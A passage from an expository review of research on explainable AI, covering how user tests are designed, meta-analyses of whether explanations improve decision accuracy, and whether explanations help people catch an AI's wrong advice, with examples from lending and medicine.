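The results of a user test depend on the instructions as well as the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' participants rejected the faulty dog-breed classifier only when they were warned about possible faults and given one particular type of explanation. If a hospital tested only reviewers who had been warned, the results would not show that unwarned reviewers would find the fault. Practice can have a similar effect. In a study of data errors for *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*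 (2022), people learned from practice cases before judging 15 more without feedback. Real auditors seldom get practice cases with known answers.

### Doing the real task

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from a simplified task carry over to a real one. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, answered the same question. It explained its answers either with photographs of four similar meals or with a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

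In one experiment, 183 people were told how much fat each meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation and made the decision themselves.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
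| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people who made the decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. The ingredient list also made people worse at rejecting wrong advice, which the prediction scores did not indicate. Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can ignore it when making a decision.

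The differences in trust are small, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Average accuracy would have hidden the most important difference. If the AI is right 75% of the time, the figures in the table average about 74% for similar meals and 73% for the ingredient list. An organisation can use that average to support a claim about how well people and the system perform together on such cases. To support a claim that people catch the system's mistakes, it needs the error detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people reject or correct.

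Asking people to think aloud as they work, a common method of usability testing, may also change the result. When Buçinca and colleagues tried it with 11 people on the decision task, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction experiment. The researchers suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. A bank that tests its letters by having officers think aloud may therefore overestimate how carefully officers will read them on a busy day.

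### How often do researchers test with people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count such tests. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications, of which 253 used terms that suggested an evaluation with people. They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included some kind of test with people. A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, gives the number as 126.

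The 0.7% is probably much too low. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and looked for words such as "human" or "user" just before words such as "evaluation", "test" or "interview". It did not include "user study" or "participants". The abstracts by Buçinca and colleagues and by Pafla and colleagues contain none of these combinations, although both describe experiments with people. Papers that the search missed were counted as untested without anyone reading them.

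Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which about one in five had tested with users. The samples differ, and the larger one includes work on scientific discovery that may not need user tests. Still, the earlier figure suggests the error could be more than tenfold.

Their reading of the 237 relevant papers is more reliable. All of these papers used terms that suggested tests with people, but 46% had not run one. Some had only compared their explanations with labels people had made earlier, which Suh and colleagues did not count as a test. The other 128 papers had run tests, but not all of the tests supported the papers' claims. Many of these papers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously flawed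 alternative, and 13 did not report how many people took part.

### What a sound test needs

Suppose the bank claims that its letters help loan officers spot wrong refusals. To test this, it needs a group of officers who see the model's decision without a letter, because they might spot many of the mistakes anyway. It also needs a group who get a letter with an uninformative reason, because getting any reason at all can change how people behave.

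The idea of an empty explanation comes from a psychology experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the researcher had only a few copies to make, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in an app that recommended meals for a mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. None of the 10 people who saw no explanations chose it, compared with 4 of 10 who saw empty explanations and 4 of 10 who saw real ones. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations.

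These groups were too small for firm conclusions. The empty text also said that the recommendation would give the best result, which may have persuaded people. But Eiband and colleagues are right to propose that researchers compare a real explanation with an empty one, to separate the effect of its content from the effect of getting any explanation.

The test should include both a group that gets an empty letter and a group that gets no letter. In the pension study, people with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than people with empty ones, but the difference from people with no explanations was not quite significant. If empty letters distract officers, comparing the real letters only with empty ones will make the real letters look better than they are.

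The test must include enough wrong refusals to estimate how often officers catch them. If officers catch 12 of 20, the rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Both intervals assume independent answers, but answers from the same officer or about the same file tend to be alike. Hase and Bansal allowed for both kinds of similarity, which is one reason their estimates were so uncertain.

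Wrong refusals may be rare in practice, so the bank will probably have to include more of them in the test than officers normally see. Officers who reject many decisions will then score better overall than they would on a normal mix of cases, so the bank should report separately how often officers rejected wrong refusals and how often they rejected correct ones.

Comparing groups takes even more people. Pafla and colleagues cite a review in which explanations changed performance by as little as 0.07 standard deviations. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference that small with 80% probability takes about 3,200 people per group, if each person contributes one score. Their own study had at least 15 per group. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has no effect.

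Test participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, a review of 229 experiments, reports that researchers often test general users when the real decisions require expertise. Suh and colleagues found many studies that used college students, and several with only two or three experts. Loan applicants and loan officers need separate tests because applicants know their own circumstances, while officers know how lenders assess risk.

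Finally, if experts rate the explanations, the bank should report how well they agree beyond chance. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of explanations on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two officers each approve 90% of letters and agree on 85% of them. Because both approve most letters, they would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ by chance alone, so kappa is only $0.03/0.18\approx 0.17$. A high kappa would show that they apply the same standard, but both could still misunderstand the model in the same way.

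### Language models in place of users

User tests are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate users with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* trained algorithms to do the user's task using the explanations and compared the algorithms' results with people's. The aim was to find promising explanations before running a full user study.

Language models now make this easier because they can process an explanation without special training. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study were language models, so their success is better evidence that explanations contain useful information than that people would find and use it. Researchers can tell a language model to process every word of a letter, which makes the test more like Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task than an officer's hurried decision. The model may also draw on more information about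 credit than most applicants have, and fill in gaps that would confuse them.

Hong and Roth also tested people, but each new use of language models as stand-ins needs its own comparison with people, because a model that matches them on yes/no questions may not match them on refusal letters. Until a bank has made that comparison, it could use language models to choose which letters to test, since letters that mislead several models are good ones to show to real officers.

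### What official guidance asks for

In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four voluntary principles for explainable AI in NISTIR 8312. A system should give reasons or evidence for its outputs, and the intended audience should be able to understand them. The explanation should accurately reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in the output is high enough.

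User tests mainly provide evidence that the audience understands the explanation. NIST treats explanation accuracy as separate from decision accuracy, so a bank that wrongly refuses an applicant could still satisfy its principles on understanding and explanation accuracy by sending a letter that explains the refusal clearly and faithfully.

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in 2022 under President Biden, called for explanations that were technically valid, meaningful and useful. It also called for research, such as user testing, to check that people could find, understand and act on those explanations. A clarity rating alone would not have shown that people could act on an explanation. The Blueprint was never binding and is now mainly of historical interest.

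The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including policymakers and end users, over the life of a system. A bank that cites it should name the group and the objective it means. If the objective is for refused applicants to find mistakes in their files, the bank should give applicants files with known mistakes and count how many of the mistakes they find.

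## Do explanations make decisions more accurate on average?

People usually make more accurate decisions with an AI's advice and an explanation than with no help, but most of that improvement comes from the advice. The best current estimate, from a meta-analysis, is that the explanation adds about one percentage point of accuracy. The meta-analysis pools many experiments because most are too small to settle the question alone.

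### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

Suppose a bank gives its loan officers an AI recommendation with an explanation. If they make better decisions than officers who work without AI, then the recommendation and explanation together help. To find out whether the explanation itself helps, the bank has to compare the first group with officers who see the same recommendation without an explanation.

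*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports experiments that allow both comparisons. Participants judged which of two income brackets a person fell into, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Some had no AI prediction and some had a prediction. Others also had a rule naming the features that were enough to produce the prediction. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, give the average accuracy of each group of 50 people:

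| Task | No AI | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Reoffending | 64% | 64% | 60% |

On the income task, predictions alone raised accuracy by 6 points. Accuracy was another 3 points higher with explanations, but that difference could easily be chance. A company could still truthfully say that its explainable AI raised accuracy by 9 points. On the reoffending task, predictions made almost no difference, and people who also saw explanations did worse. The researchers concluded that predictions tended to help but that explanations added no specific benefit.

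### What the pooled experiments show

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that were either right or wrong, and each person worked under only one condition. Haag expressed the difference between groups as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\text{mean accuracy with explanations}-\text{mean accuracy of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}$$

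The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, and dividing by it puts different tasks on a common scale. Haag's results are close to those of Schemmer and colleagues' smaller meta-analysis, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| AI advice with explanations, compared with | 2022 (9 articles) | 2026 (27 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), 5,083 participants | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76), 4,589 participants |
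| AI advice without explanations | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), 999 participants | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16), 7,706 participants |

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.52 is about 5 points and an SMD of 0.09 is about 1 point. Schemmer and colleagues list standard deviations ranging from about 5 to 17 points.

Schemmer and colleagues concluded that explanations had no effect beyond that of the advice, but they could not rule out a modest benefit. They had only 11 comparisons with unexplained advice, and two of these had nine people in each group. They also counted an AI's confidence score as an explanation, while Haag treated it as part of ordinary advice. This is one reason their earlier meta-analysis had more participants in the first comparison despite covering fewer articles.

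The effect of explanations also varies widely between studies. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could make decisions clearly worse or clearly better. Four of the articles in Haag's meta-analysis involve lending. One found that explanations sometimes lowered accuracy because people relied too much on wrong predictions, another found no significant difference, and a third found that the effect depended on the explanation method. The fourth found that explanations generally improved decisions but also brought people closer to the model's biases.

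### How reliable is the small gain?

Haag used a standard checklist to rate each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were missing details about how researchers had assigned people to groups and the exclusion of participants after the experiment had begun. Haag rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and 4 as high risk. The gain over unexplained advice was larger in the riskier studies:

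| Group | Gain over unexplained advice (SMD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of bias** | | |
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| **Type of explanation** | | |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals and rules | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Without the high-risk studies, the average gain falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. Removing five unusual results instead gives 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.16. The estimate is small either way, but the choice of studies affects whether it is distinguishable from zero. The pattern across risk levels is also uncertain. Only four studies were high risk, and Haag reports the middle group's effect as statistically significant (p = 0.02) although its interval includes zero.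 In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies had the larger effect, but the difference was not significant.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. The types may still differ, since the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include both a moderate benefit and a moderate harm. The counterfactual group also includes rules that state which features would keep the prediction the same. A bank that sends applicants counterfactuals can learn little from this group's average about how well counterfactuals work.

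### Why accuracy can rise without better judgement

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked people to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, and to answer law school admission questions. An AI gave advice with either a confidence score or an explanation. The explanations used LIME or came from human experts. Schemmer and colleagues report these accuracies, with a range where there were several versions of the explanation:

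| Task | No AI | Advice with confidence score | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 87.5–89.5% |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 90.5% | 91–92% |
| Law school questions | 58% | 69.5% | 68–70% |

People who saw explanations did much better than those without AI, but about as well as those who saw a confidence score. Haag summarizes the experiment as showing an overall gain from explanations over AI advice alone, but the explanation groups' results ranged from 1.5 points below to 1.5 points above those of the confidence-score group.

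Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The effect on average accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right. For a decision with two options:

$$\text{Accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)(1-w)$$

Here $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a$ is how often people accept right advice, and $w$ is how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a bank's AI is right 80% of the time, and officers accept 85% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. They make the correct decision in 78% of cases. If explanations raise those acceptance rates to 90% and 60%, accuracy rises to 80%, although officers catch 40% of the AI's mistakes instead of 50%. With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, the same change would lower accuracy from 71% to 70%.

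A small average gain like the one Haag found is therefore compatible with people catching fewer mistakes.

### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

A third comparison sets a person working with AI against whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. Researchers call it human–AI synergy when the combination does better than both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used this comparison in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes. On average, people did better with AI than without it (effect size 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.23). The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

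The 2024 meta-analysis did not find that explanations led to synergy. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's second comparison, because it compares experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and these could differ in many other ways, such as the task or the accuracy of the AI. Explanations can also help without producing synergy. For example, they could raise officers' accuracy from 80% to 85%, which is still worse than an AI that is right 90% of the time on its own.

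Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, extended this work to generative AI, using AI agents to find experiments and extract the results. Their 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers show a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). This time, experiments in which the AI gave explanations had larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This does not prove that explanations help, because the control groups had no AI, so the result does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. The researchers also describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

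### Would feedback make explanations more useful?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that most experiments give people little chance to learn when to rely on an AI. They re-examined the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants typically made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or being told the correct answers. Only 98 of the 370 effect sizes came from conditions with feedback.

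They then estimated synergy with and without feedback and explanations. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the ranges that hold the true average with 95% probability under their statistical model:

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

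When people had explanations, the data were about 21 times more likely under models in which feedback made a difference than under models in which it did not. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. This is plausible because someone who sees the correct answer after each case can check whether convincing explanations accompany correct advice.

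The evidence is much weaker than the factor of 21 suggests. Only 24 effect sizes are for feedback combined with explanations, and the interval for their average includes zero. They came from at most five publications, and no experiment in the whole set gave feedback to only some participants. The difference could therefore be due to the tasks or the AI systems in those few publications. When Berger and colleagues added other study characteristics to the analysis to account for this, the direction of the results stayed the same, but that cannot rule out unrecorded differences. Their list of feedback studies also contains 11 publications and more than 98 effect sizes, although their text reports 10 publications and 98 effect sizes.

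Two of those publications are evidence against the claim that feedback makes explanations useful. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback on all three tasks, yet explanations did no better than confidence scores and made people more willing to accept wrong advice. The reoffending task from 2020 also included feedback, and accuracy was lower with explanations than with predictions alone. Positive synergy shows only that people with explained advice beat both the AI and people working alone, which they might have done without the explanations.

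The re-analysis gives researchers a good reason to test feedback directly, with four groups that receive explanations, feedback, both or neither. It provides less evidence about practice, because Berger and colleagues recorded whether people had practice trials but focused their main estimates on feedback. In the three studies for which they had results for each decision, people with informative signals learned over time to follow the better-performing AI, which is different from learning to recognise its mistakes.

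Loan officers would also find it hard to get such feedback at work. They may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. A bank could instead train officers on old files that show whether the borrower repaid.

### What the meta-analyses leave out

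Haag's meta-analysis covers decisions that are either right or wrong, so it does not show whether explanations help someone set an interest rate or estimate a house price. It also leaves out explanations that people saw only after a task, although these might help people learn. It measures only accuracy, but an explanation would also be valuable if it let officers reach the same decisions in half the time.

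All 370 effect sizes that Berger and colleagues examined came from laboratory or online settings, not routine work. People in these settings had a single task, whereas a loan officer may have other duties and a queue of applicants. Professional knowledge could also matter. One article in Haag's meta-analysis tested the general public and people with medical backgrounds on diagnostic tasks and found that explanations did not consistently improve accuracy.

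Haag could not test whether faithful explanations helped more than unfaithful ones, because too few studies reported the necessary information. Where an article compared faithful or sensible explanations with random ones, Haag left out the random ones. This is reasonable for estimating what a proper explanation adds, but the average therefore does not show how much harm a bad explanation can do. It also does not show how well explanations would work if developers had first confirmed that they were faithful.

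Haag's meta-analysis covers feature attributions, examples, counterfactuals and rules, and its newest articles date from 2024. *AutoAnalysis* includes much newer systems but does not compare answers that come with explanations to answers that don't. Neither can show whether a language model's written reasons lead to better decisions than its answer alone.

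## Do explanations help people tell a right decision from a wrong one?

Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80 of them. People who see only the advice follow it in 85% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. People who also see an explanation follow it in 95% and 80% of those cases. Anyone who rejects wrong advice in a yes-or-no case gets the right answer, so the results are:

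| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 80 |

With explanations, people's accuracy rises by 4 points to 80, but they catch half as many of the AI's mistakes. They correct the AI four times and wrongly overrule it four times, so they score the same as someone who accepts every decision without looking.

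Researchers need to report how often people followed the AI's advice when it was right, as well as how often they followed it when it was wrong. The second figure isn't enough alone, because someone who rejected all the advice would catch every mistake.

Psychologists have a standard way to combine the two rates, which comes from signal detection theory:

$$d'=z(\text{share of right advice followed})-z(\text{share of wrong advice followed})$$

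The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 85% becomes 1.04. If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, $d'$ is zero, whether they accept nearly all of it or almost none. In the example, $d'$ is 0.78 without explanations and 0.80 with them. With explanations, people accept both right and wrong advice more often, but they tell the two apart about as well as before. The formula assumes that people's impressions of the advice follow a normal curve, so small differences in $d'$ mean little.

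Few experiments report enough to make this calculation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. The experiments tested various ways to improve reliance, including explanations. Seven reported an improvement, five reported harm and six reported no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices.

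Many other experiments measured only how often people agreed with the AI. In the 100-case example, agreement rises from 80 cases to 92, which would look like a success to anyone who treated agreement as a sign of well-placed trust.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice matched independent car experts' verdicts 75% of the time. Half the participants also read short written explanations of the advice.

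The explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Based on the researchers' confidence interval, the true rate with explanations could be anywhere from about 32% to 44%. A large improvement in error detection is therefore unlikely, but a small improvement or a moderate loss is possible. $d'$, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, was 0.27 without explanations and 0.35 with them, so both groups did poorly.

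Average accuracy still rose by about 3 points. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the AI's advice, and every group scored below that, so anything that made them agree more often was likely to help. Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of all decisions and were right to do so in just under a third of those cases, compared with the quarter expected if they had overridden it at random.

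The researchers also tested whether seeing more of the system's workings helps people. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts from the same AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts agreed, so their agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, but people treated it as evidence. When the verdicts agreed, participants who saw them followed right advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for those who didn't, and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

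A bank that shows its officers explanations from several methods side by side could cause the same problem. If LIME and SHAP give the same main reason for a refusal, an officer may feel more certain that the refusal is right, even though both methods describe the same model.

Explanations can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), several of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments on income and reoffending tested explanations written by a language model. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

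Accuracy did not differ significantly between these conditions, but people followed the prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions as much as with right ones, and in some conditions more. The extremely persuasive explanations did not raise agreement further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

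Participants in this experiment learned after every decision whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues argue that such feedback should make explanations more useful, but the explanations did not improve accuracy here. GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared. The researchers also generated explanations with newer models and expect similar results, but did not test those explanations on people.

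Explanations that show similar cases have produced conflicting results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) gave 274 people AI advice with a feature attribution, examples, both, or no explanation. They found no evidence that any explanation improved reliance. People who saw examples accepted wrong advice more often, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

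In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, by contrast, people rejected more wrong advice when they saw similar meals than when they saw a list of ingredients, possibly because anyone can see whether two plates of food look alike. Other kinds of examples may be harder to compare. A bank cannot assume from this result that showing officers similar past applicants will help them find mistakes.

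### Visual puzzles and law school questions

Two experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave nearly opposite results. In the first, students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing picture from eight options. In the second, they answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each condition had 20 people, who answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six. The researchers paid participants for each correct answer.

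They measured *error recovery*, the share of wrong AI answers that a person replaced with the correct one. This is stricter than the error detection rate, because rejecting a wrong answer and then picking another wrong one doesn't count.

| Support given with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | |
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
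| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| **LSAT questions** | | |
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people with written explanations recovered from 13 of 80 errors, compared with 30 of 80 for people who saw probabilities. The gap is large, but the evidence that written explanations caused it is weak. A test of all four conditions with AI support, which also included heatmaps and unexplained answers, gave p = .055, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The answers also came from different models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the group with written explanations and a specialised puzzle-solving network for the group with probabilities. Some of Claude's wrong answers may have been more tempting.

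Low recovery does not necessarily mean that people believed the AI, because some who suspected a mistake probably could not find the right answer. Students who worked without AI solved only 24.6% of these puzzles. By contrast, a loan officer who spots a wrong refusal knows the right decision, because the only alternative is to approve the loan.

The LSAT result is the best recent evidence that explanations can help. People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected 38 of its 80 errors, compared with 22 of 80 for people who saw only its answers, and they also followed more of its correct advice. If the explanations had only made people more willing to agree, those people would have followed more correct advice but corrected fewer errors. People with explanations were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the answers and 60% for the AI alone.

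However, this experiment was small and had no group that worked without AI. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery. This is unlikely for two different measures, so one set may be a copying error, and it is unclear whether the improvement in recovery was statistically significant.

In Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment, explanations of LSAT answers did no better than a confidence score. The newer experiment took its expert explanations from that one, and they were again not much better than probabilities. Only the language model's explanations made a clear difference. They may have been better written or more thorough, but the experiment was not designed to find out why they worked.

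Probabilities were a poor guide on the LSAT questions partly because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. On the puzzles, the probabilities were often spread over several options, so people could tell when to be careful. A confidence score can reveal a mistake only when the score is low. An explanation might reveal a mistake made with high confidence, if the reader can see what is wrong with the argument.

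### Wrong advice in medicine

Doctors, including very experienced ones, also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

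Training doctors to use AI did not prevent the problem in another trial that Sánchez describes. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The researchers gave half of them language model suggestions that had been altered to include serious errors in three of six cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than those who got the unaltered suggestions. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it doesn't show whether they would have done even worse.

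Neither experiment compared explained advice with unexplained advice. They show how much room there is for explanations to help, and that professional knowledge alone does not protect people from wrong suggestions. The mammogram experiment probably exaggerates the problem, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

A broader review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results for explanations. Of the 140 studies it covered, 53 dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better interpretability and diagnostic accuracy, while 22 reported that some formats increased mental effort or led to overreliance. These counts total more than 53, so some studies must have reported both.

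These counts weight small and large studies equally. They also combine interpretability with accuracy, so they do not show how many studies found that explanations helped doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

### Can the reader check the answer?

The strongest argument for explanations is that they can help people check an answer, even if they don't describe how the model reached it. Suppose an AI claims that 221 is not prime. If it explains that 221 = 13 × 17, anyone can confirm the claim with one multiplication. If it explains instead that most numbers in its training data with similar digits were not prime, that may be exactly how the AI reached its answer, but the reader still has to work out whether 221 is prime.

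Fok and Weld made verifiability the central question in a 2024 article on why explanations so rarely help people and AI do better together than either does alone. As Mishra and colleagues summarise the argument, transparency is most useful when people can use it to confirm or reject the AI's answer. Mishra and colleagues think this may account for their own results. The explanations in their study described how the AI had assessed a car's condition and specifications, which participants could already see in the listing, but gave no new evidence of the car's value, such as the prices of similar cars.

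The LSAT result fits the argument well. Everything a reader needs to judge an LSAT answer is in the question, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. An explanation of a wrong answer must contain a misreading or a bad inference, which the reader has a chance to find.

The visual puzzles are harder to reconcile with the idea that explanations help when people can check them. The pictures contain everything needed to check the answer, and a written rule such as "each row adds one shape" is easy to test in principle. Yet people with these explanations recovered from few errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words into spatial patterns takes extra mental effort. If so, explanations also have to be easy enough for people to check in practice.

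Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for results in medicine. AI support has increased detection in randomised trials of breast screening and colonoscopy, where the system marks a spot that the doctor can inspect. Checking a language model's full diagnosis, however, requires much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. In a trial with 50 doctors, access to GPT-4 barely changed their median score (76% with it and 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis because none of the trials tested it.

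But marks on an image don't help a doctor find what the system has missed, even if the doctor carefully checks every mark. In one eye-tracking experiment, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

A loan officer can check an explanation for wrong data or unlawful reasons, but cannot confirm from the application that a particular applicant would have defaulted.

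### Evidence one click away

Fact-checking is a good test of verifiability, because people can compare the AI's verdict with documents. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each assessed eight claims. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged this false with 31% certainty. Participants could open two documents. One showed that the claim misrepresented a longer quotation, according to which a windmill at a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

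Some participants got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the rest got only the verdict and a certainty score. The AI was wrong on half the claims. Participants chose whether to use its verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | $d'$ | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 | 83% |
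| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 | 55% |

People in all three groups were much better at telling right advice from wrong than the people who judged used-car prices, but the explanations made almost no difference. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. However, people who got an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, and seem to have treated the explanation partly as a substitute for it.

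Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people have access to the evidence. The results are consistent with this, but every participant had access, so the experiment cannot show that the evidence prevented overreliance. Participants could also easily avoid a wrong verdict by asking for more research instead of deciding whether the claim was true. A loan officer with a queue of applicants has to decide, and may be less willing to send a case back.

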